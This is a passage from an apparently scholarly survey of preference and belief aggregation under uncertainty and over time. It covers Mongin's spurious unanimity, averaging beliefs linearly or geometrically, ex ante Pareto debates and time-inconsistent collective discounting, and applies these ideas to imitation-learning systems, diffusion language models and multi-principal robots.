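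The town's choice of building can take this form. Suppose a combined building is worth 6 to every resident, but the council offers to choose between a pool and a library instead, based on a survey of the site. The 55 pool supporters are 70 per cent sure that the survey will lead to a pool, and the 45 library supporters are 70 per cent sure that it will lead to a library. Everyone expects a utility of 7 from the survey, so all 100 residents prefer it to the combined building. But a pool would give an average utility of 5.5 and a library 4.5, both less than the combined building's 6.

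The disagreement about the facts can be much smaller than this. Suppose Ann thinks there is a 30 per cent chance of rain tomorrow and Bob thinks 20 per cent. Both think rain unlikely, so rain cannot serve as E. But suppose they also agree that a spinner has a one in three chance of landing on red, and let E be the event that it rains or the spinner lands on red. Ann's probability for E is 53 per cent and Bob's is 47 per cent. These fall on either side of 50 per cent, which is enough for the construction. Mongin shows that whenever two people's probabilities differ at all, and events can be divided finely enough, there are infinitely many cases of this kind.

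*Robust Voting under Uncertainty* (2025) gives another example, in which supporters and opponents of an amendment each believe that more than two thirds of voters agree with them. Both groups support a rule that requires a two-thirds majority, because each expects to win under it.

### Whether such agreement has authority

Mongin argues that spurious unanimity gives a planner no reason to choose either the option everyone prefers or its opposite. A planner needs reasons for ranking one option above another, and people's preference for an option is not enough, because they may not have considered its effects. The planner must therefore look at people's own reasons. If those reasons contradict one another, the planner cannot accept them all and needs a principle beyond the Pareto principle to choose between them.

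Mongin's example is a bridge that an international organisation has offered to build between a poor, traditional country and its fast-growing neighbour. Some of the country's people want the bridge because they expect foreign goods and habits to sweep away a way of life they consider backward. The others love that way of life, and want the bridge because they expect only light traffic and a little more convenience. If the traffic turns out to be heavy, the second group will wish nobody had built it. Mongin stresses that nobody here is irrational. The problem arises because people have different reasons for the same choice, so better reasoning by each person would not necessarily remove it.

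Mongin extends the argument to cases without uncertainty. Suppose everyone knows that the bridge will both end the traditional way of life and make the poor more comfortable. One group wants the first effect and puts up with the second, and the other group does the opposite. Mongin thinks a planner has no reason to endorse this agreement either. That seems too strict if the aim is to serve people's values. Both groups know what they will get and prefer it to what they have, so the bridge raises everyone's utility and therefore the sum. The duel is different because the men hold beliefs that cannot both be right.

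### No planner can respect every agreement

Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser found in 1979 that Harsanyi's theorem fails when people's beliefs differ. Mongin (1995) proved this in *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation*, using Leonard Savage's standard theory of subjective probability. If people differ in both beliefs and values, a planner who maximises expected utility and respects every unanimous preference must adopt one person's beliefs or one person's values outright. Under the strong Pareto principle, which also requires the planner to prefer a change that benefits someone and harms nobody, no such planner exists.

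The conflict arises when people disagree about probabilities. Ann thinks event E has a 70 per cent chance and Bob thinks 30 per cent. Suppose Ann is offered a bet in which she gains 3 units of utility if E happens and loses 7 if it doesn't, and which doesn't affect Bob. Ann expects 0.7 × 3 − 0.3 × 7 = 0, so she and Bob are both indifferent, and the planner must be too. If the planner maximises a weighted sum, this is possible only if the planner also gives E a 70 per cent chance or gives Ann no weight. A similar bet for Bob shows that the planner must give E a 30 per cent chance or give Bob no weight. The planner cannot hold both beliefs, so at least one of the two gets no weight. The strong Pareto principle rules that out, because it requires the planner to care when only one of them gains, whether that is Ann or Bob.

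The argument relies on outcomes that matter to only one person. Mongin's theorem has a technical condition with a similar role, and without it the planner can sometimes give weight to everyone. For example, if everyone wants the same thing, the planner can adopt their shared values and average their beliefs.

The theorem does not apply to a system that copies unanimous choices, because such a system is not a consistent maximiser. It treats E as 70 per cent likely when it bets for Ann and as 30 per cent likely when it bets for Bob. A planner has to drop either consistency or the ex ante Pareto principle. Mongin reports that most writers would drop the Pareto principle, and he regards spurious unanimity as an independent reason to do so.

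### Agreements that should count

Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler restrict the Pareto principle to lotteries, which they define as options for which everyone agrees on the probability of each possible outcome. If everyone is indifferent between two lotteries, the planner must be too. They prove that a planner who maximises expected utility meets this condition if and only if the planner's utility is a weighted sum of people's utilities and the planner's probabilities are a weighted sum of people's probabilities. The weights on probabilities must add up to 1, and they can differ from the weights on utilities. Further conditions make all the weights positive.

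A condition about probabilities everyone agrees on determines what the planner believes even when people disagree. The proof begins with an event to which everyone gives a probability of one half. Everyone is indifferent between receiving a prize if the event happens and receiving it if it doesn't, so the planner must be indifferent too and must also give the event a probability of one half. When events can be divided finely enough, this requirement forces the planner's probability for every other event to be a weighted average of people's probabilities.

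The restricted condition doesn't apply directly to the duel, because the men disagree about who will win. With equal weights, the duel's value under the average utilities and probabilities is −2. Gilboa and colleagues conclude only that the men's agreement is no reason for society to endorse a duel, not that nobody should ever fight one. They cite the decision theorist Howard Raiffa, who took a similar view of expert panels in 1968. Every expert may prefer a to b while the average utilities and average probabilities favour b, and Raiffa thought it right to follow the averages.

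Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, propose a test that does not require people to agree on any probabilities. An agreement to swap one option for another counts if everyone affected prefers the swap, and if they would all still prefer it under some single belief, which none of them has to hold.

They contrast two deals. In the first, Ann thinks there is a two in three chance that oil will cost more than $100 a barrel in a year, and Bill thinks the chance is one in three. Each puts in a dollar. Ann takes both if the price is above $100, and Bill takes both if it is not. Each expects to end up with $1.33. But the total is always $2, so no single belief could lead them both to expect a gain, and the deal fails the test. A broker could charge each 10 cents and they would still agree, although together they would be certain to lose 20 cents. A system that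 copied their choices would keep accepting the same offer.

In the second deal, Agnes has an idea for a company that will make $10 million if it succeeds and lose the initial $1 million if it fails. She puts the chance of success at 90 per cent but won't risk her own money. Barry puts it at only 30 per cent, but he agrees to supply the $1 million in return for half the profit. He expects to gain 0.3 × 5 − 0.7 × 1 = 0.8 million dollars. The deal passes the test because it would suit both of them at any shared probability of success above one in six, so their agreement doesn't depend on their differing estimates.

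This test is directly connected to aggregated values. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler prove that a suitable shared belief exists exactly when, for every way of weighting the people affected, the swap raises the weighted sum of their utilities in at least one state of the world. If a unanimous choice fails the test, then under some weights it cannot raise the sum in any state, as with equal weights in the duel.

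Checking whether a suitable belief exists requires people's utilities but not their actual beliefs, which are hard to observe. However, the hypothetical belief may be absurd given the evidence. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler defend this leniency by arguing that if each person may be wrong, all of them may be. A planner also can't use the test to decide what to do when an agreement fails it, whereas a planner who averages beliefs and utilities can rank every pair of options.

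### Averaging beliefs and learning from news

A planner who takes a linear average of people's probabilities has a problem when news arrives. Bayes' rule, the standard method for revising probabilities, sets the probability of whatever the news rules out to 0 and scales up the rest in proportion. Dietrich illustrates the problem with a variation on the duel. There are three possibilities: the first man is stronger and would win, the second man is stronger and would win, or the second man has a better weapon and would win. The first man gives these probabilities of 85, 5 and 10 per cent, and the second man 15, 15 and 70 per cent. Both men value winning at 1. The first values dying at −5, as before, but the second is reckless and values it at 0.

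A planner who averages their utilities values a win by the first man at 0.5 and a win by the second at −2. Then everyone learns that the second man doesn't have a better weapon.

| Beliefs | First man's chance, before | Value of duel, before | First man's chance, after | Value of duel, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First man | 85% | 0.10 | 94% | 0.67 |
| Second man | 15% | 0.85 | 50% | 0.50 |
| Planner, linear average of current beliefs | 50% | −0.75 | 72% | −0.19 |
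| Planner, old linear average updated by Bayes' rule | 50% | −0.75 | 83% | 0.08 |
| Planner, geometric average | 50% | −0.74 | 80% | 0.01 |

The planner who averages the men's revised beliefs still rejects the duel, but the planner who revises the old average accepts it. The two methods differ because revising the average gives more weight to whoever thought the news more likely. The first man had given the news a 90 per cent chance and the second 30 per cent, so the first man's weight becomes three times the second's. A planner who averages the men's beliefs again after every piece of news cannot reliably carry out a plan, and anyone who controls when the news arrives can influence the decision.

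Dietrich's solution is to average beliefs geometrically. With two people and equal weights, the planner multiplies their probabilities for each possibility, takes the square root, and rescales the results to add up to 1. When news excludes some possibilities, Bayes' rule multiplies each person's remaining probabilities by a constant. The rescaling removes these constants, so the planner gets the same probabilities from averaging before or after the news.

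Dietrich proves that when people's utilities stay fixed and there are at least three possibilities, the only rules that meet three conditions combine utilities in a weighted sum and beliefs in a weighted geometric average. The conditions are: the planner revises beliefs by Bayes' rule, small changes in people's preferences never cause a jump in the planner's, and the planner is indifferent between two options whenever everyone is indifferent between them and has the same probabilities for everything.

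Dietrich's Pareto condition is weaker than the restricted one because, unlike that condition, it does not count agreement on a probability as genuine when people agree for conflicting reasons. In his example, everyone thinks that leaving the European Union would harm the British economy. Some think so because they believe that government advisers predict harm and are reliable, and others because they believe that the advisers deny it and are mistaken.

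### When the pooled evidence contradicts everyone

People can even agree on a probability, each reason correctly from what they know, and all be wrong. Mongin shows this with an urn of many black balls and a few white ones. Suppose 10 per cent are white. Ann and Bob each draw a ball, look at it in private and put it back. Each then states the probability that they drew an even number of white balls (0 or 2) between them.

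Suppose both have drawn white. Ann knows that the number of white balls is even only if Bob drew white too, so she puts the chance at 10 per cent. Bob reasons the same way. But an observer who knows the set-up and hears both answers can tell that both drew white, because anyone who had drawn black would have said 90 per cent. The observer can therefore be certain that the number is even, though Ann and Bob each think that unlikely.

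A system that copied their judgement would bet against an even number and lose. Ann and Bob want the same thing here, so the error doesn't come from a conflict of values. It is rare in this game, because both draw white only one time in 100. When Ann and Bob agree, they are right 81 times out of 82, but an observer who understands where their opinions come from is right every time. If Ann and Bob tell each other their answers, each can infer what the other drew, and both will correctly conclude that the number is even.

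The restricted Pareto condition gives the wrong answer in this case. Ann and Bob both give two white balls a probability of 10 per cent, so a planner who follows the condition must do the same. The linear average is also 10 per cent. The geometric average can do better, but only if the planner asks Ann and Bob for the probability of each combination of balls. Ann gives the remaining 90 per cent to hers being the only white ball, and Bob gives it to his being the only one. Two white balls is the only combination that both consider possible, so the geometric average gives it a probability of 100 per cent.

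If the planner asks only whether the number is even, the geometric average is 10 per cent as well. Dietrich acknowledges that geometric averages are sensitive to how finely the possibilities are described, and regards the fact that linear averages are not as the main argument for them. Geometric averaging also gives everyone a veto, since a possibility that one person rules out gets zero probability. This is helpful when that person has seen the evidence, as Ann has, but harmful when they are merely stubborn.

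### Separating values from beliefs

Perhaps one theorem shouldn't settle both how to combine values and how to combine beliefs. In *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty*, Pivato and Tchouante (2024) argue that combining values is an ethical problem and combining beliefs is a problem about evidence, and that a good method for one may not suit the other. Their theorem derives a weighted sum of utilities without restricting the planner's beliefs.

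Pivato and Tchouante rely on events to which everyone assigns nearly the same probability, however much they disagree about the world. Two people may disagree about whether tomorrow will be warm, but both will give about a one in ten chance that the sixth decimal place of the temperature is a 7. Their probabilities get closer at later decimal places. Pivato and Tchouante apply the Pareto principle only to options that depend on events like these, in the limit where the remaining disagreement vanishes. They prove that this is enough to make the planner's utility a weighted sum of individual utilities.

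This supports using a weighted sum as the benchmark even when people disagree about the facts. The planner can then take probabilities from the most reliable source, such as a record of past surveys in the town's case. An imitator can't do this, because each choice it copies already combines a person's values with that person's beliefs.

Pivato and Tchouante use a separate condition for beliefs, which applies when everyone ranks the relevant outcomes the same way. If each person has precise probabilities, the planner's probabilities must then be a weighted average of theirs. In the urn example this again gives 10 per cent, so the result about values seems more secure than the result about beliefs.

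Other economists have asked whether the impossibility disappears if people's beliefs are imprecise. Earlier work showed that when each person considers a range of probabilities plausible, a planner who follows the ex ante Pareto principle can give weight to everyone only if the ranges overlap. Nakamura (2026), in *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?*, lets people regard some probabilities as more plausible than others, and finds that the planner can then give weight to everyone only if they all consider the same probability the most plausible. If Ann's most plausible figure for rain is 60 per cent and Bob's is 61 per cent, the planner must ignore one of them, even if each considers the other's figure almost as plausible as their own.

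Kurata and Nakamura (2025), in *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions*, show that spurious unanimity can arise even when people have the same imprecise beliefs. In their example, two politicians, Ann and Bob, compare a reform with the status quo, which is worth 0 to both. In one state of the world the reform is worth 30 to Ann and −70 to Bob, and in the other state these values are reversed. Both consider any probability from 20 to 80 per cent plausible for each state. Ann would expect to gain 10 from the reform if her good state had an 80 per cent chance, so she won't say that the status quo is at least as good. Bob won't say so either, because he would expect the same gain if the other state had an 80 per cent chance.

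Suppose the planner must also refuse to say so whenever everyone else refuses. In a later paper, Kurata and Nakamura found this requirement compatible with giving everyone weight when the probabilities are known. But they prove that when people share a range of beliefs and their values are sufficiently varied, the requirement forces the planner to adopt one person's values. In the politicians' case, it conflicts with the sum of utilities, which is −40 for the reform in both states.

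They avoid this result by applying the requirement only where people want the same outcomes. The planner's utility can then be a weighted sum that counts everyone. The planner's range of beliefs must include at least one weighted average of each combination of beliefs that the individuals find plausible. For example, if Ann's range for an event is 60 to 80 per cent and Bob's is 20 to 30 per cent, the planner's range must include at least one value between 30 and 60 per cent. The drawback of a wide range is that the planner will often be unable to say which option is better.

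### A gamble that everyone wants

Ex ante and ex post judgements can conflict even when everyone agrees about the probabilities. Suppose a fair coin will decide which of two people gets 10 and which gets 0, and the alternative is 4.9 for each. Both people prefer the gamble because it gives each of them an expected 5, so a system that copies them accepts it. A planner who adds up utilities also accepts it, since the total is always 10 with the gamble and 9.8 with the alternative. But an ex post egalitarian, who judges the final outcomes and cares about equality between people, may prefer 4.9 each to 10 for one person and nothing for the other.

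Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve (2012), in *Decide as You Would with Full Information!*, defend the egalitarian's choice. In their example, two children, Adam and Bill, will go blind unless a stranger, Teresa, chooses one of two medicines and gives it to both. One medicine leaves each child with a considerable visual impairment, worth 0.8 on a scale where full sight is 1. The other leaves one child fully sighted and the other severely impaired, at 0.65, and each child has an equal chance of either outcome. The risky medicine gives each child a higher expected utility, 0.825, so the ex ante Pareto principle favours it.

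Suppose Teresa thinks that helping the worse-off child matters enough to justify a small loss in total utility. If she knew which child would be the lucky one, Adam or Bill, she would choose the safe medicine for the other's sake. So she already knows that she would choose the safe medicine if she had full information, whatever it turned out to be. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve consider it a basic requirement of rationality that she choose it now.

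The argument is not a general case against taking risks. If Adam were the only child, a fully informed Teresa would choose the risky medicine in one case and the safe one in the other, so she could not know in advance which she would choose. The argument is also compatible with valuing a fair chance. If having had an equal chance makes an unequal result less unfair, Teresa should count that as part of the outcome, which might make the risky medicine the better choice.

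In *Assessing risky social situations*, Fleurbaey (2009) looks for a rule that respects people's attitudes to risk when no inequality is at stake. A common egalitarian method adds up the square roots of people's utilities and takes the expected value. This penalises inequality, but it also rejects some gambles that everyone wants and that leave everyone equal. Suppose two people can either have a utility of 4.9 each for certain or toss a fair coin that gives both of them 10 or both of them 0. Both prefer the coin toss because its expected utility is 5 each, but the method rejects it because its expected sum of square roots is 3.2, compared with 4.4 for the certain option.

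Fleurbaey instead converts each outcome into the level of utility that would be just as good if everyone had it, and then averages those levels. With square roots, 10 for one person and 0 for the other is as good as 2.5 for each, so the original gamble is worth 2.5, which is less than 4.9. If both people get 10 or both get 0, the gamble is worth 5, which is more than 4.9. One drawback is that the rule makes it difficult to evaluate a policy for part of a population separately. A decision about people alive today could depend on how well off their ancestors were.

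### Deferring to people's own judgement

The main defence of the ex ante Pareto principle appeals to people's autonomy. If Adam and Bill were adults who understood the odds, both would ask for the risky medicine, and refusing them would look paternalistic. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve reply that Adam and Bill's preferences depend on not knowing who will be lucky, and that it isn't clear how following imperfectly informed preferences promotes autonomy. They add that autonomy covers only the choices a person has a right to make, and the medicine belongs to Teresa.

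The point about information is more persuasive for the duel than for the medicine. A planner who hears both duellists knows that they cannot both be right, and so has reason to distrust their confidence. In the medicine case, Adam and Bill already know the true odds, and Teresa knows no more than they do about who will be lucky. She differs from them only in caring about inequality between them. Whether overriding them serves their values depends on whether they care about that inequality too.

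It may not even be clear that everyone expects to gain. *Frege's Puzzle and the Ex Ante Pareto Principle* argues that the principle, as usually stated, is incomplete. In the coin gamble, Ann and Bob each expect 5, but if we call them "the winner" and "the loser", the loser can expect only 0. The paper favours the stricter way of completing the principle, which requires a policy to be better for everyone under every way of picking people out. The gamble doesn't meet this requirement if descriptions like "the loser" are allowed.

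Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve accept that the answer changes if Adam and Bill have each appointed the decision-maker to pursue their expected interests. Such an agent may well have good reason to do what they both want. They apply the distinction to the US Preventive Services Task Force, which recommended against routine mammograms for women in their forties in 2009 because it judged that the expected harms slightly outweighed the expected benefits for each woman.

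Doctors and officials, as the women's agents, should not advise screening that is likely to do each woman more harm than good. But the Task Force was also a public body with a responsibility for how health is distributed. Suppose it could make screening worthwhile for each woman by taking money from services that give every woman a modest benefit. Each woman's overall expected benefit might then be slightly lower than without screening, but fewer women would die early. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve think the Task Force could have reason to make that change, even if every woman, judging by her own expected health, would vote against it.

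## Decisions taken in sequence

The losses described so far arise because people differ in their values or beliefs, or make mistakes. When one choice affects the value of the next, imitation can fail even people who want the same thing, know all the facts and never make a mistake.

### Two stages that have to match

Hikers cross a valley in two stages, and at each stage they can go north or south. Going north twice leads to one mountain hut, going south twice leads to another, and going once in each direction leads into a bog. Everybody values either hut at 10 and the bog at 0. Half of the hikers go north twice and half go south twice, so they all get 10.

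A frequency matcher that chooses independently at each stage goes north half of the time, as the hikers do. It therefore takes the four possible routes equally often. Two of them, which no hiker took, end in the bog, so it averages 5. The average falls as more stages have to match, to 0.63 with five stages and 0.02 with ten.

Picking one hiker at random and copying the whole route gives 10. Drawing the first stage at random and then copying only hikers who made the same first choice also gives 10. As with the three judges, the second method works only if the system knows what it did earlier. If the northern and southern paths look different, it can tell from its surroundings, but if every stage begins at an identical signpost, it needs a memory.

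Copying the most common choice also works if slightly more than half of the hikers go north, since the system then goes north twice. It can fail with three stages. If a third of hikers go north-north-south, a third north-south-north and a third south-north-north, the most common choice at every stage is north, so the system goes north three times, which no hiker did. Majority answers to linked questions can contradict one another in the same way.

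Drawing each step afresh does no harm when the value of each decision doesn't depend on the others. Suppose a canteen picks one soup for Monday and one for Friday, and people enjoy Friday's soup equally whatever they ate on Monday. A person's expected utility is then

Σ p₁(x)u₁(x) + Σ p₂(x)u₂(x)

where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of each soup on the two days, and u₁ and u₂ are the person's utilities. Each sum depends only on one day's probabilities, so fresh draws and a single drawn person give everyone the same expected utility. They stop being equivalent if people tire of eating the same soup twice, or if Monday's choice uses up Friday's ingredients.

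### Machines that switch plans halfway

Some language models make the hikers' mistake with words. Most models write one word at a time, based on the words before it, but diffusion language models can fill in several at once. *Rethinking Soft Tokens for Parallel Decoding in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a prompt that asks for either "Harry Potter" or "Star Wars" and leaves two blanks. A model that predicts the blanks independently can make "Harry Wars" the most likely answer. Choosing the first word before predicting the second avoids this. *ParallelBench* (2025) found that filling in words in parallel severely reduced quality even on trivial tasks.

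Robots can have the same problem with movements. *Diffusion Policy* (2023) notes that a robot that draws each action separately may jitter between two valid paths, and avoids this by predicting a whole sequence of actions. According to *IMLE Policy* (2025), any model that accurately captures varied behaviour risks such switching. To prevent it, the paper's method generates several possible movements and chooses the one closest to the unfinished part of the previous plan. Memory also helped in a test in *Behavior Transformers* (2022), where the model reproduced three distinct patterns of behaviour better when it could see its recent history.

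These failures are easy to miss if a test scores one step at a time. *Physical AI* therefore recommends measuring how often a robot succeeds with each strategy and whether it sticks to one, instead of its average distance from the recorded movements.

### Averaging people's patience

Groups also make decisions in sequence when they share benefits over time, and their members often differ in patience. A discount factor measures patience as the value today of one unit of utility in the next period. Suppose Ann's discount factor is 0.5 and Bob's is 0.9. A planner who weights them equally values a unit of utility next period at (0.5 + 0.9)/2 = 0.70, and a unit two periods away at (0.25 + 0.81)/2 = 0.53. The first period of delay reduces the unit's value by 30%, while the second reduces the remaining value by about 24%.

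This makes the planner reverse its plans. If the choice is between 10 units next period and 14 units the period after, the planner compares 0.70 × 10 = 7 with 0.53 × 14 = 7.42 and decides to wait for the 14. One period later, the choice is between 10 units now and 14 next period, which are worth 10 and 9.8, so the planner takes the 10. Neither person has changed their mind, since Ann wanted the 10 all along and Bob wanted the 14.

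In *Collective Dynamic Choice*, Jackson and Yariv (2011) prove that any weighted sum has this present bias if people all value each period's benefits in the same way, each person discounts at a constant rate, and at least two people with positive weight have different rates. At longer delays, the most patient people dominate the sum because everyone else has discounted the benefits to almost nothing. With Ann and Bob, the ratio between successive periods rises from 0.70 to 0.76 to 0.81 and approaches Bob's 0.9.

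An economist who estimates one set of preferences from a population's average behaviour may therefore find a present bias that no individual has.

Jackson and Yariv also asked people in a laboratory to choose streams of payoffs on behalf of others with different discount factors. Three quarters of these planners showed a present bias, and fewer than 2 per cent were consistent over time. Tokens of three colours stood for three time periods, so nobody waited for a reward. The inconsistency therefore came from how the planners combined other people's interests, not from their own impatience.

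### Why one discount factor doesn't solve the problem

A planner could avoid reversals by using the same discount factor between every pair of periods, but may then reject something everyone wants. For example, the table shows how much three people with discount factors of 0, 0.5 and 1 value each of three streams of benefits.

| Benefits in periods 1, 2 and 3 | Discount factor 0 | Discount factor 0.5 | Discount factor 1 |
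|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 10, 10 | 10 | 17.5 | 30 |
| 11, 4, 16 | 11 | 17 | 31 |
| 12, 4, 13 | 12 | 17.25 | 29 |

If the group consists only of the people with discount factors of 0 and 1, both prefer 11, 4, 16 to the even stream. A planner who uses their average discount factor, 0.5, prefers the even stream, which violates the Pareto principle.

Jackson and Yariv prove that any smooth collective utility function that respects unanimous preferences and is time consistent must use the discount factor of one member of the group. If everyone's discount factor is different, the function must match that member's preferences entirely. Time consistent here means, roughly, that the ranking of two streams doesn't change if both are postponed by a period, and doesn't depend on periods in which the streams are identical.

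Majority voting doesn't help. When all three people vote, (11, 4, 16) beats the even stream, (12, 4, 13) beats (11, 4, 16), and the even stream beats (12, 4, 13), each by two votes to one. A system that copied the most common choice between each pair would cycle among the three without settling on one.

Random dictatorship avoids reversals if the same person makes every decision. Suppose a reward requires waiting ten consecutive days, and half the population would wait. A system that copies one randomly drawn person for all ten days gets the reward half the time, while one that draws a new person each day gets it about once in 1,000 attempts.

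### Letting the weights change

Millner and Heal (2018), in *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice*, object that Jackson and Yariv's definition combines the requirement that a group carry out its plans with the requirement that it rank future benefits in the same way whatever the date. A group can meet the first requirement without the second, and still give weight to everybody, by multiplying each person's weight by their discount factor after every period.

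If Ann and Bob start with equal weights, their weights after one period are in the ratio 0.5 to 0.9, or 36 and 64 per cent. The planner then values a unit of utility next period at 0.36 × 0.5 + 0.64 × 0.9 = 0.76, so waiting for the 14 units still looks better than taking 10 now. After ten periods, Ann's weight is only 0.3 per cent. Millner and Heal show that changing the weights this way gives the same decisions as keeping them equal and adding up lifetime utilities, as Ann and Bob valued them at the start. Ann's small weight may seem unfair, since she may care a great deal about the tenth period once it arrives, but it reflects how little she cared about that period when the group made its plan.

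Silviu Pitis reaches the same rule for machines in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*. In his example, a system chooses each day between play, which is worth 0.5 with a discount factor of 0.5, and work, worth 0.3 with a discount factor of 0.9.

| Plan | Total value on the first day |
|---|---|
| Play every day | 1.00 |
| Work every day | 3.00 |
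| Play for one day, then work | 3.20 |
| Play for two days, then work | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and start work tomorrow. The next day the system faces the same choice, so it puts off work again. It ends up playing every day, which is the worst of the four plans.

Pitis proves that no fixed weights can prevent such reversals in general. If one person is indifferent between two policies, only the other's preference affects the planner, who must discount as that person does. The same argument applies with the two people swapped, so the planner would need two different discount factors at once.

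Letting rewards depend on history solves the problem. After one day of play, the weights become 0.5 for play and 0.9 for work. Starting work immediately is then worth 0.9 × 3.00 = 2.70, while playing for another day first is worth 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.9 × 3.00 = 2.68, so the system starts work. It needs to store only one extra number for each objective.

But if the system never revises its plan, the first day's preferences control all later days. Pitis thinks people shouldn't be stuck with their ancestors' preferences, and suggests replacing a small part of the inherited weights with fresh ones at each step. In one simulation, people gradually came to value occasional play during the first ten days. A system that kept 95 per cent of the inherited weights at each step scored 3.16 out of a possible 3.20 by the first day's standards, and later settled into playing every tenth day. Choosing the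 percentage is a value judgement about how much earlier preferences should count.

### Rewarding accurate predictions

The weights also have to change if people disagree about what will happen and the policy must be Pareto optimal by each person's own beliefs, meaning that no other policy would raise one person's expected utility without lowering someone else's. Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, illustrate this with a robot that will divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Alice is 90 per cent sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90 per cent sure that it will be green.

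If the robot always splits the cake, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when the cake is red and to Bob when the cake is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both therefore prefer the second policy. A robot that maximises a sum with fixed weights can't follow this policy, because the colour doesn't affect what the cake is worth to either of them.

Critch and Russell prove that a policy is Pareto optimal in this sense only if it maximises a sum of expected utilities in which each person's weight is proportional to

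initial weight × probability the person gave to what the system has observed

The probability is conditional on the system's own actions. If Alice and Bob start with equal weights, seeing a red cake changes their weights to 0.9 and 0.1. Giving Alice the whole cake then scores 27, and splitting it scores 20. If everyone has the same beliefs, the weights never change relative to one another, and the result reduces to Harsanyi's weighted sum.

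*Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) also lets the system choose between policies at random, but only once, before it starts. The system doesn't switch between them afterwards, so it avoids the problem of the hikers who end up in the bog.

The bet is harder to defend as a way of serving aggregated values. Splitting the cake gives a total utility of 40, while the bet gives 30 whatever the colour. No single belief about the colour would make both people prefer the bet, so a planner who ignores agreements that rest on conflicting beliefs would reject it. Critch and Russell aim instead to make shared systems attractive enough that people, companies or countries choose them over building rival ones. Their approach requires everyone to keep to the bargain after the bets are settled, and Bob may not want to when he sees a red cake.

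A person who predicts more accurately also gains influence over questions that have nothing to do with prediction. Suppose Ann always expects a 70 per cent chance of rain and Bob always expects 30 per cent. After five dry days, Bob's weight relative to Ann's has grown by a factor of (0.7/0.3)⁵, or about 69. If the system then chooses music for both of them, it will almost always follow Bob's taste.

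### Combining forecasts before or after the news

Giving accurate forecasters more weight is easier to justify if the weight applies only to their beliefs. *(Non-)Commutative Aggregation* (Yang, 2024) describes two experts who are asked about a disease. Alice thinks there is a 90 per cent chance of no outbreak and a 10 per cent chance of a mild one. Bob is certain of a severe outbreak. Then news arrives of an outbreak of unknown severity.

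Alice is now certain that the outbreak is mild, and Bob is still certain that it is severe. Averaging their revised opinions gives each possibility 50 per cent. Averaging their original forecasts instead gives 45 per cent to no outbreak, 5 per cent to a mild one and 50 per cent to a severe one. Revising this average after the news raises the chance of a severe outbreak to 10/11, or 91 per cent.

Dietrich argues for geometric averages on the principle that the order shouldn't matter. Yang disagrees, because the original forecasts show that Alice considered an outbreak unlikely, which is a reason to trust Alice less. The geometric average doesn't exist in this example, since Alice and Bob between them rule out all three possibilities. Yang proves that if the order never matters and the planner also meets two conditions about respecting the experts' shared opinions, the planner must copy one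 expert. Yang therefore applies the principle only when the experts agree on the probability of everything that the news rules out. Linear averages meet this weaker requirement.

A system that copies people's current opinions has no record of who predicted the news. To give better forecasters more weight, it would also have to keep people's earlier forecasts.

### Learning from one's own actions

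An imitator that takes account of its own history also changes how much weight it gives each person, but for a different reason. By Bayes' rule, it favours the people who would have been most likely to produce that history. If the world responds in the same way whoever acts, each person's weight is proportional to

initial weight × probability that the person would have taken the system's actions

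Suppose Ann would hold a daily event indoors and Bob would hold it outdoors. An imitator of the two picks indoors or outdoors at random on the first day. If it picks indoors, all its weight moves to Ann, and it stays indoors however many dry days follow. Critch and Russell's system would instead shift its weight towards Bob, because his forecasts were more accurate.

In the hikers' case, a system should learn from past actions, since once it has gone north it should keep copying people who went north. But suppose that only one hut is open each day, and the hikers know which one. Half of the trips still go north twice and half go south twice, and every hiker still gets 10. A system without the hikers' knowledge can't do as well. If it copies a whole route at random, it finds the hut closed half of the time and averages 5. It also has no reason to expect this, because every hiker in the record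 found their hut open. The system doesn't learn to check which hut is open either, because no hiker needed to.

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) calls this kind of error a self-delusion. In its example, an expert knows which of two boxes contains a prize and always opens that one. An imitator without this knowledge opens a box at random, treats its own choice as if the expert had made it, and becomes certain that it will find the prize, though the real chance is one half. The solution is to treat the system's own actions as interventions, which give it no evidence about facts it didn't know when it acted. Critch and Russell's formula also treats actions this way. The error doesn't arise if the system can observe everything that guided the expert.

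Language models can also be misled by their own mistakes. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of words with a number for each, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. A model with a 99 per cent chance of being right at each step would have an even chance of completing about 69 steps without a mistake. In the main test, models answered without reasoning first. The best of them was almost always right on the first turn but fell below an even chance within 15 turns.

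To find out why, the researchers replaced the models' earlier answers with answers containing a chosen share of errors. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the model was at turn 100. Sinha and colleagues suggest that models learn to predict likely continuations, and a text full of errors is likely to continue with more errors. Larger models were no less affected, but models that reasoned before answering were unaffected. The difficulty of each step also seems to matter. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) reports that models could keep an accurate count when they only had to add one at each turn.

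## Inferring each person's values and maximising their sum instead

Instead of copying what people do, a system could observe or question each person, infer their utility function, put all the functions on a common scale, and choose the option with the highest sum. In the town, a system that did this correctly would construct the combined building, which is worth 9 to everyone, although no resident names it as a favourite. But each step can go wrong, and a maximiser's mistakes can do far more harm than an imitator's.

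The main advantage of inferring values is that they still apply in new circumstances, where there is no behaviour to copy. Denmark has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars, and the tax has varied little, so past behaviour reveals little about how Danes would respond to a lower one. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes how economists estimated consumers' preferences from their choices under the high tax and then simulated alternatives. In the simulations, a lower tax on new cars and a higher one on fuel made most citizens better off, raised revenue and cut carbon emissions. The paper also reports that Google Maps improved the quality of its recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent by using preferences inferred from 110 million trips. That project fitted a preference function to pooled trips, so it is stronger evidence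 for inferring values than for adding them up person by person.

### Behaviour fits many values

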